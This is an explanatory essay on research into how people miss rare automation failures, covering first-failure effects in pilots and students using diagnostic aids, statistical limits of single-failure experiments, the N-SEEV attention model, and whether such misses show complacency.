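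Reading mammograms is quicker, and the 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues came closer to having the tool fail only once. Its first ten AI suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists' responses to the first wrong one amount to a single-failure experiment. However, the published averages combine those responses with responses to the 11 wrong suggestions that followed.

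## The first failure and the failures after it

The failure in a single-failure experiment is both rare and the first one the person has encountered with that tool. The critics' objection is about rarity, but the person may miss the failure simply because it is the first.

An operator might have seen an alarm system fail three times in ten years, so the next failure would be rare but not the first. Single-failure experiments test people who have never seen the tool fail, while experiments with frequent failures test people who saw it fail a few minutes ago. In Rovira's experiment, for example, the aid was wrong on at least a fifth of decisions. An experiment would match this operator better than either kind if the tool failed, worked correctly for a long time and then failed again.

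The longer a failure affects people, the more misleading a single-failure experiment is. If the effect wears off within weeks, operators will respond to the next failure much as newcomers would, but if it lasts for years, the experiment will exaggerate how often operators miss failures.

The first-failure effect is the tendency of people to handle the first tool error they meet worse than later ones. The usual explanation is that people begin with high trust in a tool and check it too little to catch its first error. That error sharply lowers their trust, which recovers slowly, so they are still wary when the next error comes. This explanation draws on work by John Lee and Neville Moray in 1992 and by Merlo, Wickens and Yeh in 2000.

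### Pilots and unexpected events

*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009), the largest comparison of first and later events, pooled 26 papers on how pilots in flight simulators responded to surprises such as an aircraft on the runway, a warning light or an impossible instruction from air traffic control. It included a study only if the event was clear and nobody had trained the pilots for it or hinted that it might happen. Each pilot met one such event or very few, such as one in each condition of the experiment.

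| Share of events that pilots missed | First event | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 48% | 29% |
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |

The later events were also rare, so the comparison comes fairly close to varying pilots' experience while keeping events rare. On these figures, applying the miss rate from first events to pilots who had already encountered one would overstate their miss rate by 19 percentage points.

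Pilots were no better at noticing an event inside the cockpit when they had already met one. Hooey and colleagues suggest that the first cockpit event in the simulator was less of a surprise because pilots bring expectations from real flying, where they deal with events on the instrument panel much more often than with surprises outside. If this is right, the operator who has met three failures in ten years may resemble a pilot watching the instruments, because both have met such events before the experiment begins. But this doesn't explain why pilots who half expected cockpit events still missed 41% of them. Those events may have been harder to notice.

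The pooling method also allows other explanations. Hooey and colleagues added up misses across studies, so one miss among five pilots and 30 among 50 would count as 31 among 55. A study with one event per pilot adds only to the first column of the table. If such studies used harder events, first events would have a higher miss rate even if experience made no difference. The table also seems to omit some studies, because the paper's overall miss rate for cockpit events, 39%, is lower than the rate in either column.

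Most of these events were not tool errors, but one comparison shows how a tool changed what pilots noticed. A highway-in-the-sky display draws the planned flight path in perspective, like a road through the air. Across ten studies, pilots with the display missed 45% of the events outside the window, and pilots without it missed 22%. For first events alone, the figures were 55% and 33%. Both groups missed more first events, but the gap between them barely changed, from 23 points to 22. A single-event experiment may therefore exaggerate how often people miss an event and still give a good estimate of how much a tool adds to the misses. However, the display had not failed. It probably drew pilots' eyes away from the window, and the effect might be different with a tool that people trust to warn them.

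Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review cites an experiment that found no first-failure effect, reported in Wickens, Gempler and Morphew's *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance* (2000). Pilots had to avoid another aircraft with the help of a display that predicted both flight paths and was occasionally wrong. They knew how unreliable the predictions were and divided their attention fairly appropriately between the predictions and the aircraft's actual positions, which may be why the first error caused no special difficulty. The result fits the idea that the effect depends on whether people expect a failure, and that they can learn to expect one before they meet one in the experiment.

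### Wrong diagnoses in a simulated spacecraft

A general warning that a tool is imperfect seems to have less effect than knowing how often it fails. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave such a warning to engineering students looking after the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. The system kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits until a part broke. An alarm then came on, and the student had to diagnose the fault and order the right repair.

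In the first of two experiments, 42 students had an automated aid that diagnosed each fault, and 14 diagnosed faults themselves. Students could check a diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds. They also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to an icon that appeared about twice a minute. The experimenters told them to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair.

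The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over about two hours, then got one wrong. Of the 42 students who used it, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 students without the aid identified the same fault correctly. The experiment thus tested commission errors against a manual baseline. The group without the aid was small, but the difference of 36 percentage points is too large to be explained by the difficulty of the fault.

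Eleven of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to detect the error. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues think the 11 looked at the readings without taking them in.

The second experiment separated first failures from later ones. It tested 88 other students in four groups of 22. All used the version of the aid that carried out the repair once the student approved it. The aid's final diagnosis was wrong for everyone and came after either five or 20 correct ones. For half the students, the aid had also misdiagnosed the first fault. Everyone expected a session of five half-hour blocks, so nobody could guess when the last fault would come.

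| Correct diagnoses just before the final one | Followed the final diagnosis when it was the first failure | Followed it when it was the second failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The overall difference is statistically significant, but only barely by Fisher's exact test (*p* ≈ .05), which is better suited to such small counts. This difference is direct evidence of a first-failure effect for wrong advice, because only chance determined which students encountered an early failure.

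The students most like the experienced operator are those who saw a failure, then 20 correct diagnoses, and then another failure. Two of these 22 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with three of the 22 who had seen only correct ones. The difference is about five percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19 points. The protection may have worn off after 20 correct diagnoses, or it may have lasted and the groups were too small to show it.

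The clearer contrast, six students against none, is weaker evidence about rare failures. When only five correct diagnoses separated the aid's two failures, it was wrong on two of seven faults, or 29%, and students may reasonably have concluded that it failed often. With 20 correct diagnoses in between, the error rate was two in 22, or 9%.

First-failure rates also vary a good deal between similar experiments. With the same version of the aid, five of 14 students in the first experiment followed the first wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones, while three of 22 in the second did so after 20. That difference is larger than the one between first and second failures, although chance could explain it. Preparation may also have contributed. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's earlier report of the second experiment, *Misuse of automation*, describes a 45-minute practical test that students had to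 pass before taking part.

### How long the effect of a failure lasts

Manzey and colleagues also tracked trust and checking in the two groups that worked through 20 correct diagnoses. Students who had experienced an early failure still trusted the aid less after five correct diagnoses. Their trust rose over the next ten, and the researchers estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for that failure. A second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

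Students who had met an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, while the others opened 92.0%. The students with no experience of failure therefore skipped about three times as many checks (8.0% compared with 2.6%). This difference did not change significantly over two hours, even while trust was recovering.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with other influences in between, such as workload and the effort a choice requires. So a student can come to trust the aid again and still keep a habit of checking that takes only a few clicks.

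A model of trust alone would poorly predict how an experienced operator behaves. Lee and Moray modelled how people's trust changed as they ran a simulated plant. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) explains that their model used only the present step and the one before, because adding earlier steps did not improve its fit. An older failure can still matter in such a model, as it does under the delta rule, if it lowered the trust that people carried into the next step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the difference in trust between someone who has just seen a failure and someone who hasn't shrinks by a tenth with every correct output. About 12% of it remains after 20 correct outputs (0.9²⁰), and almost none after 100. On this rule, a failure several years ago would have almost no effect on the operator's trust today, but the operator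 might still be checking more carefully because of it.

A driving experiment found that checking can return to normal quickly too. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people ride in a simulated self-driving car on a highway. They could watch videos on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. In the last of three 15-minute drives, the car twice swerved strongly towards the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. The experimenters asked about trust eight times during each drive and used eye-tracking glasses to measure how much people watched the road.

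Trust fell immediately after the first swerve. Among people who experienced the failures early in the drive, it began to rise within ten seconds of the end of the second swerve and recovered fully by the end of the drive. They watched the road more during the failures but then went back to their videos, and by the end they watched the road about as much as at the start. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant. A longer period of good performance therefore did not clearly make the first failure more damaging to trust, although the whole drive lasted only a quarter of an hour.

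Several differences between the two tasks could explain why the students kept checking and the drivers didn't. Drivers had videos to watch, and the experimenters had not told them to check anything in particular. A strong swerve is also obvious, so drivers could reasonably wait for the next one before looking up. A wrong diagnosis looks like a correct one until someone checks it, so a person who has been misled by one has a reason to keep checking. An alarm that fails to sound is more like the wrong diagnosis in this respect. The operator's caution might therefore last longer than the drivers' did, but two hours of checking in a laboratory is weak evidence about habits over ten years.

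Neither experiment gives a complete picture of missed failures. Ebinger and colleagues measured drivers' trust and gaze but not whether they noticed the swerves, and the drivers had already seen gentler swerves in an earlier drive. In the second spacecraft experiment, five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had made all the necessary checks, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. A lasting habit of checking reduces the risk of following bad advice, but some people keep checking and stop paying attention to what they see.

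### When a first failure can stand for a rare one

If a tool fails seldom enough, most of the people who meet a failure will be meeting their first. Suppose that failures occur at random and that each person can expect to meet *m* of them during their whole time with the tool. The share of failures that are the first for the person who meets them is

(1 − e⁻ᵐ) / *m*.

The numerator is the chance that a person meets at least one failure, because anyone who does has exactly one first failure. The last column of the table shows the result if people missed 48% of first failures and 29% of later ones, as the pilots did with unexpected events.

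| Failures a person can expect to meet | Share that are first failures | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 47% |
| 1 | 63% | 41% |
| 3 | 32% | 35% |
| 10 | 10% | 31% |

The miss rates are only an illustration, because most of the pilots' events were not tool errors. But the shares apply to any tool whose failures are independent. If operators can expect three failures in ten years, half of them will wait more than two years for the first. A first-failure result describes those operators well during that wait. It also describes new staff and people with a newly installed tool, because they have not yet seen the tool fail either.

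A first-failure result can represent rare failures in general when most users will never see more than one. For tools that fail a few times in a career, it can do this only if the effect of each failure wears off before the next. The evidence on this is mixed and covers only hours. If the effect lasts, the miss rate from a single-failure experiment may be too high for someone who has already seen three failures. The rate could also be too low, because several years without a failure could make an operator rely on the alarm more than anyone does after two hours in a laboratory.

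## What one observation per person can show

A person can experience a tool's first failure only once, so a single-failure experiment gets one result from each participant, who either catches the failure or misses it. *Test Scenarios for Rare Events* (Newman and Foyle, 2003) describes a 1982 flight test in which the pilots believed the researchers were measuring how well they followed a radio navigation course. At a moment the pilots could not predict, a safety pilot closed a valve, and two gyroscopic instruments ran down. The pilots said afterwards that the failure had surprised them, but a repeat would have surprised them much less.

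Newman and Foyle say that most experiments on failure detection can get only one valid data point from each pilot. Psychologists usually have more data from each person. Wickens (2001) observes in *Attention to safety and the psychology of surprise* that most research on attention analyses typical or average behaviour, although surprising events often trigger accidents.

### How precise the result is

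In the search-feed experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, 34% of 73 people caught the one target that the automation missed. The exact 95% interval for the share of such people who would catch it runs from about 23% to 46%. The method used to calculate this interval captures the true share in at least 95% of experiments. The experiment is good evidence that most such people would miss the target, but the share who would catch it could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly half. If only 12 people had taken part and six had caught the target, the interval would run from 21% to 79%.

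A rough margin of error on either side of an observed share *p* is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of people.

Comparing two groups takes many more people than estimating one rate. Suppose that 50% of people catch a failure by hand and 30% catch it with a tool. For a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

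7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true rates. That comes to about 90 per group. If the rates were 50% and 40%, it would be about 385. With 20 people per group, as in Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment, the rates would have to be roughly 50% and 12%. A null result from a single-failure experiment of that size says very little about whether the tool made people miss more.

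Testing more participants would make the 34% figure more precise, but it wouldn't show how detection varies between people. Everyone might have had a 34% chance of catching the target, or about a third of people might always catch such targets while the rest never do. Both possibilities produce the same data when each person meets only one failure. The difference matters to an employer because choosing the right staff would solve the problem in the second case and do nothing in the first. Foroughi and colleagues recommend designing systems for the individual operator, but one target per person isn't enough to identify the operators who need help. Their eye-tracking data are more promising for that purpose because they include many measurements per person.

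### Missing a failure and not reporting it

If someone sees something odd but says nothing because they decide the tool is probably right, they are counted as having missed the failure. In signal detection theory, a low detection rate can come from poor sensitivity or from a strict standard of evidence for reporting a failure. To separate the two, an experimenter also needs to know how often people report a failure when there isn't one.

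If 34% of people report a real failure and 1% report one at a comparable moment when the tool is working, their sensitivity (*d′*) is about 1.9. If the false-report rate is 0.1% instead, *d′* is about 2.7. The second group detects failures at the same rate, but distinguishes them from normal operation much better and needs more evidence before reporting one. People's responses to the tool's correct outputs can supply the false-report rate, but telling 1% from 0.1% requires a great many responses.

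Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* by testing about 25,000 people online, each with a single critical trial. Their experiments were on inattentional blindness and involved no automation. In inattentional blindness, people busy with one task fail to report something plainly visible, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through a basketball game.

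In the largest experiment, with 8,069 people, participants counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of a box. For three-quarters of them, an orange or green shape also crossed the display for five seconds on the critical trial. The rest saw no extra shape. Asked whether they had noticed anything new, 71% of those shown a shape said yes, and so did 7.2% of those who were not. These figures give a *d′* of about 2.0. People with the same sensitivity but no preference for either answer would have said yes to about 84% of the shapes, so nearly half of the 29% of shapes that people denied noticing can be put down to caution. (They would also have reported a shape 16% of the time when there was none.)

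In another experiment, people who denied noticing an extra line had to say which side it had been on. They were right 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of them evidently had more information than their first answer suggested.

An experimenter could do the same with a tool by including a group whose tool never fails, but the testing would take much longer. Nartker and colleagues needed only a few short trials from each person, whereas Foroughi's participants supervised the automation for 40 minutes. Testing 8,069 people for that long would take nearly 5,400 hours. Experimenters also can't control what people are doing during an online study. Nartker and colleagues mention participants who may have missed the shape because of a sneeze, a pet or a smoke alarm. It would also be hard to recruit thousands of airline pilots for such a study or put them in a simulator.

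Nartker and colleagues pooled everyone's answers into one "super subject", as if a single observer had done thousands of trials. Pooling can make people's sensitivity look lower than it is if they differ in how much evidence they require. It also can't show whether any particular person saw the shape.

### Why 20 failures are worth about three

An alternative is to have the tool fail many times for each person. Twenty failures with one participant are less informative than one failure with each of 20 participants, because one person's results tend to resemble each other. A careful person catches most failures and a careless one misses most, so each result after the first few adds less information.

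Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of failures per person and *ρ* is the correlation between two results from the same person. With 20 failures and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Dividing 20 by 6.7 gives about three, so each person is worth about three independent observations. Further failures hardly help, because at this correlation no number of them can make one person worth more than 3.3 observations (1/*ρ*).

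A correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but Skitka's experiment suggests it is reasonable. If every student had had the same 65% chance of following each of the aid's six wrong directives, about 8% of them would have followed all six (0.65⁶), but nearly a quarter did. A correlation of 0.25 to 0.3 would produce about that many if the students' individual rates followed a beta distribution, a common model of how probabilities vary between people. This estimate is rough because the experiment had only 40 students.

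At a correlation of 0.3, the comparison between 50% and 30% would need about 30 people per group with 20 failures each, instead of 90 with one failure each. The number of people needed would fall only about threefold, even though each person would face twenty times as many failures.

Newman and Foyle describe an experiment by Hofer and colleagues in which 12 pilots each met 16 unexpected events, such as a frozen airspeed display or an aircraft on the runway, for a total of 192 observations. If these were independent, a miss rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.3 between responses from the same pilot, they would provide only as much information as about 35 independent observations, and the margin would be about 15 points.

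The design effect matters less when each person works both with the tool and without it, because comparing people with themselves largely cancels out differences between careful and careless people. But by the second condition, participants have already met failures in the first. Fischer, Haines and Price ran into this problem in 1980, when they showed each pilot an aircraft on the runway twice, once with a head-up display, which projects flight information onto the view ahead, and once without. Pilots reacted faster the second time. Newman and Foyle consider it "highly questionable" to use more than one such encounter per pilot.

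The 20 failures in the example have the same problem, because only one of them is the person's first. At the miss rates in the pooled pilot data, the average over all 20 would be 30%, almost the same as the 29% for later events alone. This average would be more precise than a result from a single failure, but it would hardly reflect the first failure. Hofer's pilots faced an event in every sequence of take-off and approach, so they had good reason to expect the next one.

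### Saving the failure for the last trial

Experimenters can avoid some of this by putting the most disruptive failure last. Foyle and Hooey (2003), in *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, recommend this for testing new cockpit systems. In their plan, 80–90% of the main trials are normal and the rest contain mild or moderate surprises, such as a wrong taxi instruction from a controller. The final trial contains an event that would change how people behave in any later trials.

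In one simulation, the captain's head-up display showed a wrong taxi route, while a map that both pilots could see showed the correct one. One first officer sharply told the captain to communicate more. This happened in the last trial, so it could not affect the earlier results. If it had happened halfway through, the disagreement and the crew's lower trust in the display could have affected every later trial.

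Those earlier trials also show how each crew normally performs, so researchers can check that the pilots were paying attention just before the failure. The design therefore makes better use of simulator time than a session run only to deliver one failure. Foyle and Hooey met designers of two warning systems whose tests included events requiring an alert on every trial, or on about 90% of them, because the designers did not want to waste simulator time on uneventful trials.

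But the final trial still gives only one result per person or crew. Foyle and Hooey acknowledge that this design often lacks statistical power and that researchers often can't use it to compare conditions. The failure also comes when people have had the most practice and are probably most tired, so the experiment can't show how they would have handled it at the start. The mild surprises in Foyle and Hooey's plan may also make people more alert by the last trial. In a stricter version by Wickens and Long in 1995, pilots found the runway clear on every landing until the last, when an aircraft was on it.

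### Pooling small studies

If one laboratory can test only a few dozen pilots, researchers can combine results from many laboratories. Hooey and colleagues did this because many of the simulator studies they found were too small to support conclusions individually. Pooling does not control for other differences between the studies, such as the pilots' experience, and also sorting the studies by each of these differences would leave too few events in each category.

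The significance tests in the pooled analysis also treat every event as an independent observation, but some pilots faced several events and so contributed several results. The design effect therefore applies here too, and the differences are less certain than the tests indicate.

The results can depend heavily on how researchers group the studies. Two papers from the project disagree about whether pilots miss more events outside the window or inside the cockpit. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) reports that pilots missed 55% of events outside and 19% of those inside. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a longer journal article, gives 23% and 41% for events that were not the pilot's first. The 55% and 19% may be a mistake, since the shorter paper also concludes that pilots did better with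 events in the view ahead.

Records from real work would add observations without an experiment, but they are hard to interpret. In *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events*, Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2010) had hoped to include air traffic controllers' responses to conflict alerts at five centres. But the controllers had probably noticed nearly all the alerts they did not respond to and judged them to be false. Counting these alerts as misses would have greatly enlarged the sample but made the miss rate meaningless.

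### Simulating where pilots look

Researchers can run the same surprising event through a computer model thousands of times without the model learning to expect it. The project's researchers used a model called N-SEEV (noticing, salience, expectancy, effort and value), which simulates a pilot's eye movements around the cockpit and estimates how long the pilot would take to notice an event.

The model divides the pilot's view into areas, such as the window and the altimeter, and gives each a score:

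attractiveness = salience − effort + expectancy + value.

Salience is how much an area stands out. Effort is how far the eye must move to reach it. Expectancy reflects how often something changes there, and value reflects how important the area is to the pilot's tasks. These four terms, which can have different weights, determine an area's score. The eye is more likely to move to an area with a higher score. If staying put and moving to another area score equally, both are equally likely.

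The researchers then add an event, such as a shape that appears at the top of the window. The simulated eye fixes on two places a second and is more likely to notice the event if it is already looking nearby. A run counts as a miss if the eye has not noticed the event after 15 fixations, or 7.5 seconds. The predicted miss rate is the share of misses in 1,000 runs. The researchers set the expectancy of the event to 0 for a pilot's first surprise and to 0.2 for later surprises.

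They tested the model on three comparisons from the pooled studies: first events against later ones, the window against the cockpit, and flying with a highway-in-the-sky display against flying without it. Gore and colleagues give the figures:

| Event | Predicted miss rate | Observed miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| First event, outside the window | 39% | 50% |
| Later event, outside the window | 29% | 23% |
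| Later event, inside the cockpit | 48% | 41% |
| First event, outside, with the highway display | 41% | 55% |
| First event, outside, without the highway display | 28% | 33% |

Wickens and colleagues report a correlation of 0.72 between predicted and observed miss rates over six data points, and call the evidence for the model convincing. With so few points, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.97, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Only five of the points are distinct, because later events outside the window appear in two of the comparisons. Counting those events once lowers the correlation to 0.67.

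The model's predictions were off by eight percentage points on average. A constant guess of 37.5%, the observed average, would have been off by 11, so the model did somewhat better.

Some of that advantage may come from tuning. The researchers had set most of the model's values using earlier experiments, but they also tried a limit of ten seconds instead of 7.5, and an expectancy of 0.1 instead of 0.2 for later events, each time keeping the value that best fitted the pooled data. Wickens and colleagues call the test "postdictive", since the researchers already had the results they were using the model to explain.

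The model did worst on the comparison that matters most for single-failure experiments. It predicted that pilots would miss first events outside the window 10 percentage points more often than later ones, but the observed gap was 27 points. Wickens and colleagues suggest that more of the first-event studies used the highway display, which would have raised the miss rate for first events. They also suggest a first failure may differ in kind from later ones, not just in being less expected. If so, the model can't fully reproduce the effect of a first failure by lowering its expectancy setting.

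N-SEEV also leaves out much of what automation bias involves. It simulates only visual attention, so it could represent a pilot who seldom looks at a gauge because of an alarm, but not one who checks the gauge and still believes the alarm.

Gore and colleagues calculate a margin of error of at most about three percentage points for the predicted miss rates, which covers only the randomness of the simulation. Running the simulation a million times would shrink the margin to about a tenth of a point, but it would not make the model behave more like a pilot. The researchers then used N-SEEV to make predictions for cockpits that did not yet exist. For example, the model predicted that pilots responsible for keeping their own distance from other aircraft would miss 52% of surprising events outside the window, and 83% if they were also dealing with an engine failure. Wickens and colleagues propose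 using such predictions to choose which situations to test with real pilots.

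## Whether missing a rare failure shows bias

Even if thousands of people missed the same rare failure, they might all have been monitoring well. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection in *Attention and complacency* (2000), and Moray repeated it in a paper of his own in 2003. The objection matters most for single-failure experiments, where a missed failure is often the only evidence of complacency.

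### How a good monitor can miss a failure

The argument starts from the premise that people have limited attention, so watching one system leaves less time to watch others. The gauge experiment supports this, since people missed far more of the monitor's errors when they had two other jobs to do.

A sensible person therefore decides how often to look at each system based on how often it fails and how much harm a failure does. A very reliable system needs few looks, so it may well fail while the person is looking at something else. Moray and Inagaki conclude that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency by itself. A researcher also has to work out how often the person should have looked. Moray called monitoring at the best rate "eutactic", looking too seldom "complacency", and looking too often "scepticism".

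For example, suppose an operator has to look at a dial to find out whether a pump has stopped. Each look costs one unit of effort, and each minute that the pump stands idle unnoticed costs 200 units. If the pump stops once every *F* minutes on average and the operator looks every *T* minutes, a stoppage goes unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average. The total cost per minute is then

1/*T* + 100*T*/*F*,

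which is lowest when *T* = √(*F*/100). If the pump stops every 100 minutes, the operator should look once a minute. If it stops every 100 hours, the operator should look about every 7.7 minutes. An experimenter who allowed two minutes to notice a stoppage would find that the operator of the unreliable pump missed none and the operator of the reliable pump missed about three-quarters. Yet both looked exactly as often as they should have.

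Moray and Inagaki also disliked the word "complacent". *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that to use it is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the system's design may be at fault. The article also reports that British rail investigators listed complacency and over-familiarity as a factor in 75% of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that they had examined since 2005. In one near miss in 2015, workers near Doncaster walked back along an open line after lunch without having the trains stopped. They had done the same earlier without incident, and after the near miss they all agreed that they had been complacent.

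The workers behaved the same way on both walks, so the near miss can't have made them complacent on the second. But one safe walk was poor evidence that the next would be safe, and they may have been complacent both times.

The objection is consistent with automation causing people to miss failures. Someone with good reason not to check a tool still lets it replace their own judgement and will still miss its errors. Gegoff and colleagues accept that people adapt logically when they check a reliable tool less, and that this can lead them to accept its rare wrong advice. An airline may need to know how many failures its pilots will miss, whether or not the pilots are to blame.

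### What a check is worth

A tool that gives separate outputs, such as diagnoses or drafted notes, makes the calculation simpler. Suppose a check costs one unit, a missed error costs 500, and a check catches 80% of errors. Checking an output pays if

error rate × 0.8 × 500 > 1,

which means that more than one output in 400, or 0.25%, must be wrong. The table compares the total cost of checking everything with the cost of checking nothing.

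| Error rate | Cost of checking all of 10,000 outputs | Cost of checking none |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 130,000 | 600,000 |
| 0.25% | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 10,100 | 500 |

Failing to check is a serious mistake when the error rate is 12%, as in Skitka's experiment. But when the rate is one in 10,000, the effort of checking everything is about 20 times greater than the expected harm from checking nothing, so a person who misses the one error may have acted reasonably.

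An unrealistically high error rate can therefore provide clearer evidence of bias than a realistic one, because people who miss an error can't argue that checking was a waste of time. It is less useful for estimating how often people are biased in practice, where tools may be reliable enough to justify not checking. In Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment, for instance, it is harder to call a miss a mistake than it would be if the monitor had failed every few minutes.

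These conclusions depend on the stakes. If a missed error causes a loss of 50,000 units instead of 500, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above one in 40,000, so it is a mistake not to check a tool that errs once in 10,000 outputs. The objection is therefore weak where a check takes a few seconds and an error could bring down an aircraft.

The stakes are usually much lower in a laboratory, which makes even the high-error experiments less conclusive. At a 12% error rate, checking is worth the effort only if missing an error is more than about ten times as bad as having to do one check (1 / (0.12 × 0.8)). A student who loses nothing by pressing the wrong button may not think a miss is that bad. Calling the student biased requires judging them by how important the experimenters asked them to consider the task.

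People also need some reason to believe that a tool is reliable. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard result in probability, gives a rough idea of how much they can learn from its record. If someone starts by considering every error rate equally likely and then sees *n* correct outputs and no errors, they should put the chance that the next output is wrong at

1 / (*n* + 2).

After 18 correct diagnoses, as in the first spacecraft experiment, that chance is 5%, which is 20 times the 0.25% threshold in the example. It would take 398 correct outputs to reach the threshold. People can reasonably start out expecting fewer failures than this rule implies, particularly if someone has told them that the tool is good. But a couple of dozen correct outputs can't by themselves justify treating a tool as though it hardly ever failed.

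Some evidence also suggests that people in this kind of experiment monitor less well than they could. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated a penalty for how people divided their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. According to the model, the best way to monitor was the same however reliable the automation was, yet people using automation with constantly high reliability incurred a higher penalty. The threshold example may explain why reliability made no difference to the best strategy. If a tool that is wrong 12% of the time is already worth checking every time, a tool that is wrong 40% of the time can't be checked any more often.

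### Measuring the checks instead of the misses

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey answered the objection in 2008 with an experiment that measured complacency even when the aid was right. Their 24 participants did much the same task as the students in the spacecraft experiments, with the same kind of aid, and the computer recorded which readings they opened. The researchers scored how thoroughly participants checked each diagnosis by comparing these readings with a list of those needed to verify it.

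The experiment also tested whether training could reduce complacency. All participants were warned that the aid might fail, but only some experienced failures during training. Those participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though the training did not eliminate complacency. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants (five of 24) followed the aid when it eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. The 95% interval for that rate is about 7% to 42%. Participants who checked incompletely were more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis, but some who skipped checks still caught the error.

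Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), used the same method with 23 engineering students and found much more complacency. On average, the students opened 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed a wrong diagnosis at the end. During the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, the students who would later follow the wrong diagnosis opened 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who would catch it. This difference existed before the aid gave any wrong diagnosis, so bad luck at the moment of failure can't explain it.

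This experiment used a different kind of failure in training. For about half of the students, the aid failed to announce two of ten faults. Afterwards, these students looked at readings about 19 times a minute while the aid was silent, compared with 14 for the others. In the test, 18% of them overlooked the first unannounced fault, as did 80% of the others. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others and followed the wrong one about as often.

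Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had earlier found the reverse. Wrong diagnoses in training led people to check diagnoses more closely, but not to watch the system more between alarms. Experiencing a failure seems to make people careful only about that kind of failure. In the 2019 experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, by contrast, people divided their attention almost evenly among displays of different reliability. Telling an alarm from a diagnosis may be easier than telling three similar displays apart.

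The effect of training does not show that the other students were complacent in Moray's sense. A student who has seen an aid miss two of ten faults has good reason to watch more closely than one who has seen it catch all ten. If the aid failed only once in 10,000 cases in real use, the same training might make people check too much.

### Whether people should check everything

A verification score treats a complete check as the ideal. The researchers derived their list of readings from an analysis of the task, without accounting for the time and effort a check takes or the aid's error rate. A participant who skips a check therefore loses the same number of points whether the choice was sensible or careless.

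The score also depends on which readings the researchers put on the list. In their first spacecraft experiment, Manzey and colleagues used one list of the readings students needed to verify a diagnosis and a longer list that added readings that were merely useful. Students opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average, and this figure did not fall over two hours. Their use of the longer list did fall, so they became more complacent only when scored against that list. Manzey and colleagues interpret the pattern as students learning to skip readings they didn't need.

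Students also skipped more steps when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when a diagnosis required two readings, 93.1% when it required three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and see how it responded. People who weigh whether a check is worth the effort would do this, but so would people who dislike effort.

If only time matters, the students who skipped checks were right to do so. Suppose that checking a diagnosis takes 15 seconds and that approving a wrong one wastes two minutes, one on the useless repair and one on finding the real fault. Checking then saves time on average only when more than 12.5% of diagnoses are wrong (15/120). The aid was wrong on one of 19, or about 5%.

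But the students were looking after a life-support system, where two wasted minutes could matter a great deal, and the experimenters had told them to check every diagnosis. Checking every output is a fair standard when the job requires it, as it does for a doctor who signs a drafted note, or when errors are disastrous and checking takes little effort. It is too strict for most other tools, where a score below 100% shows only that people checked less than they could have.

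### Looking without noticing

Some people followed the wrong advice even after making every necessary check. This was true of 11 of the 18 students who followed it in the first spacecraft experiment. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

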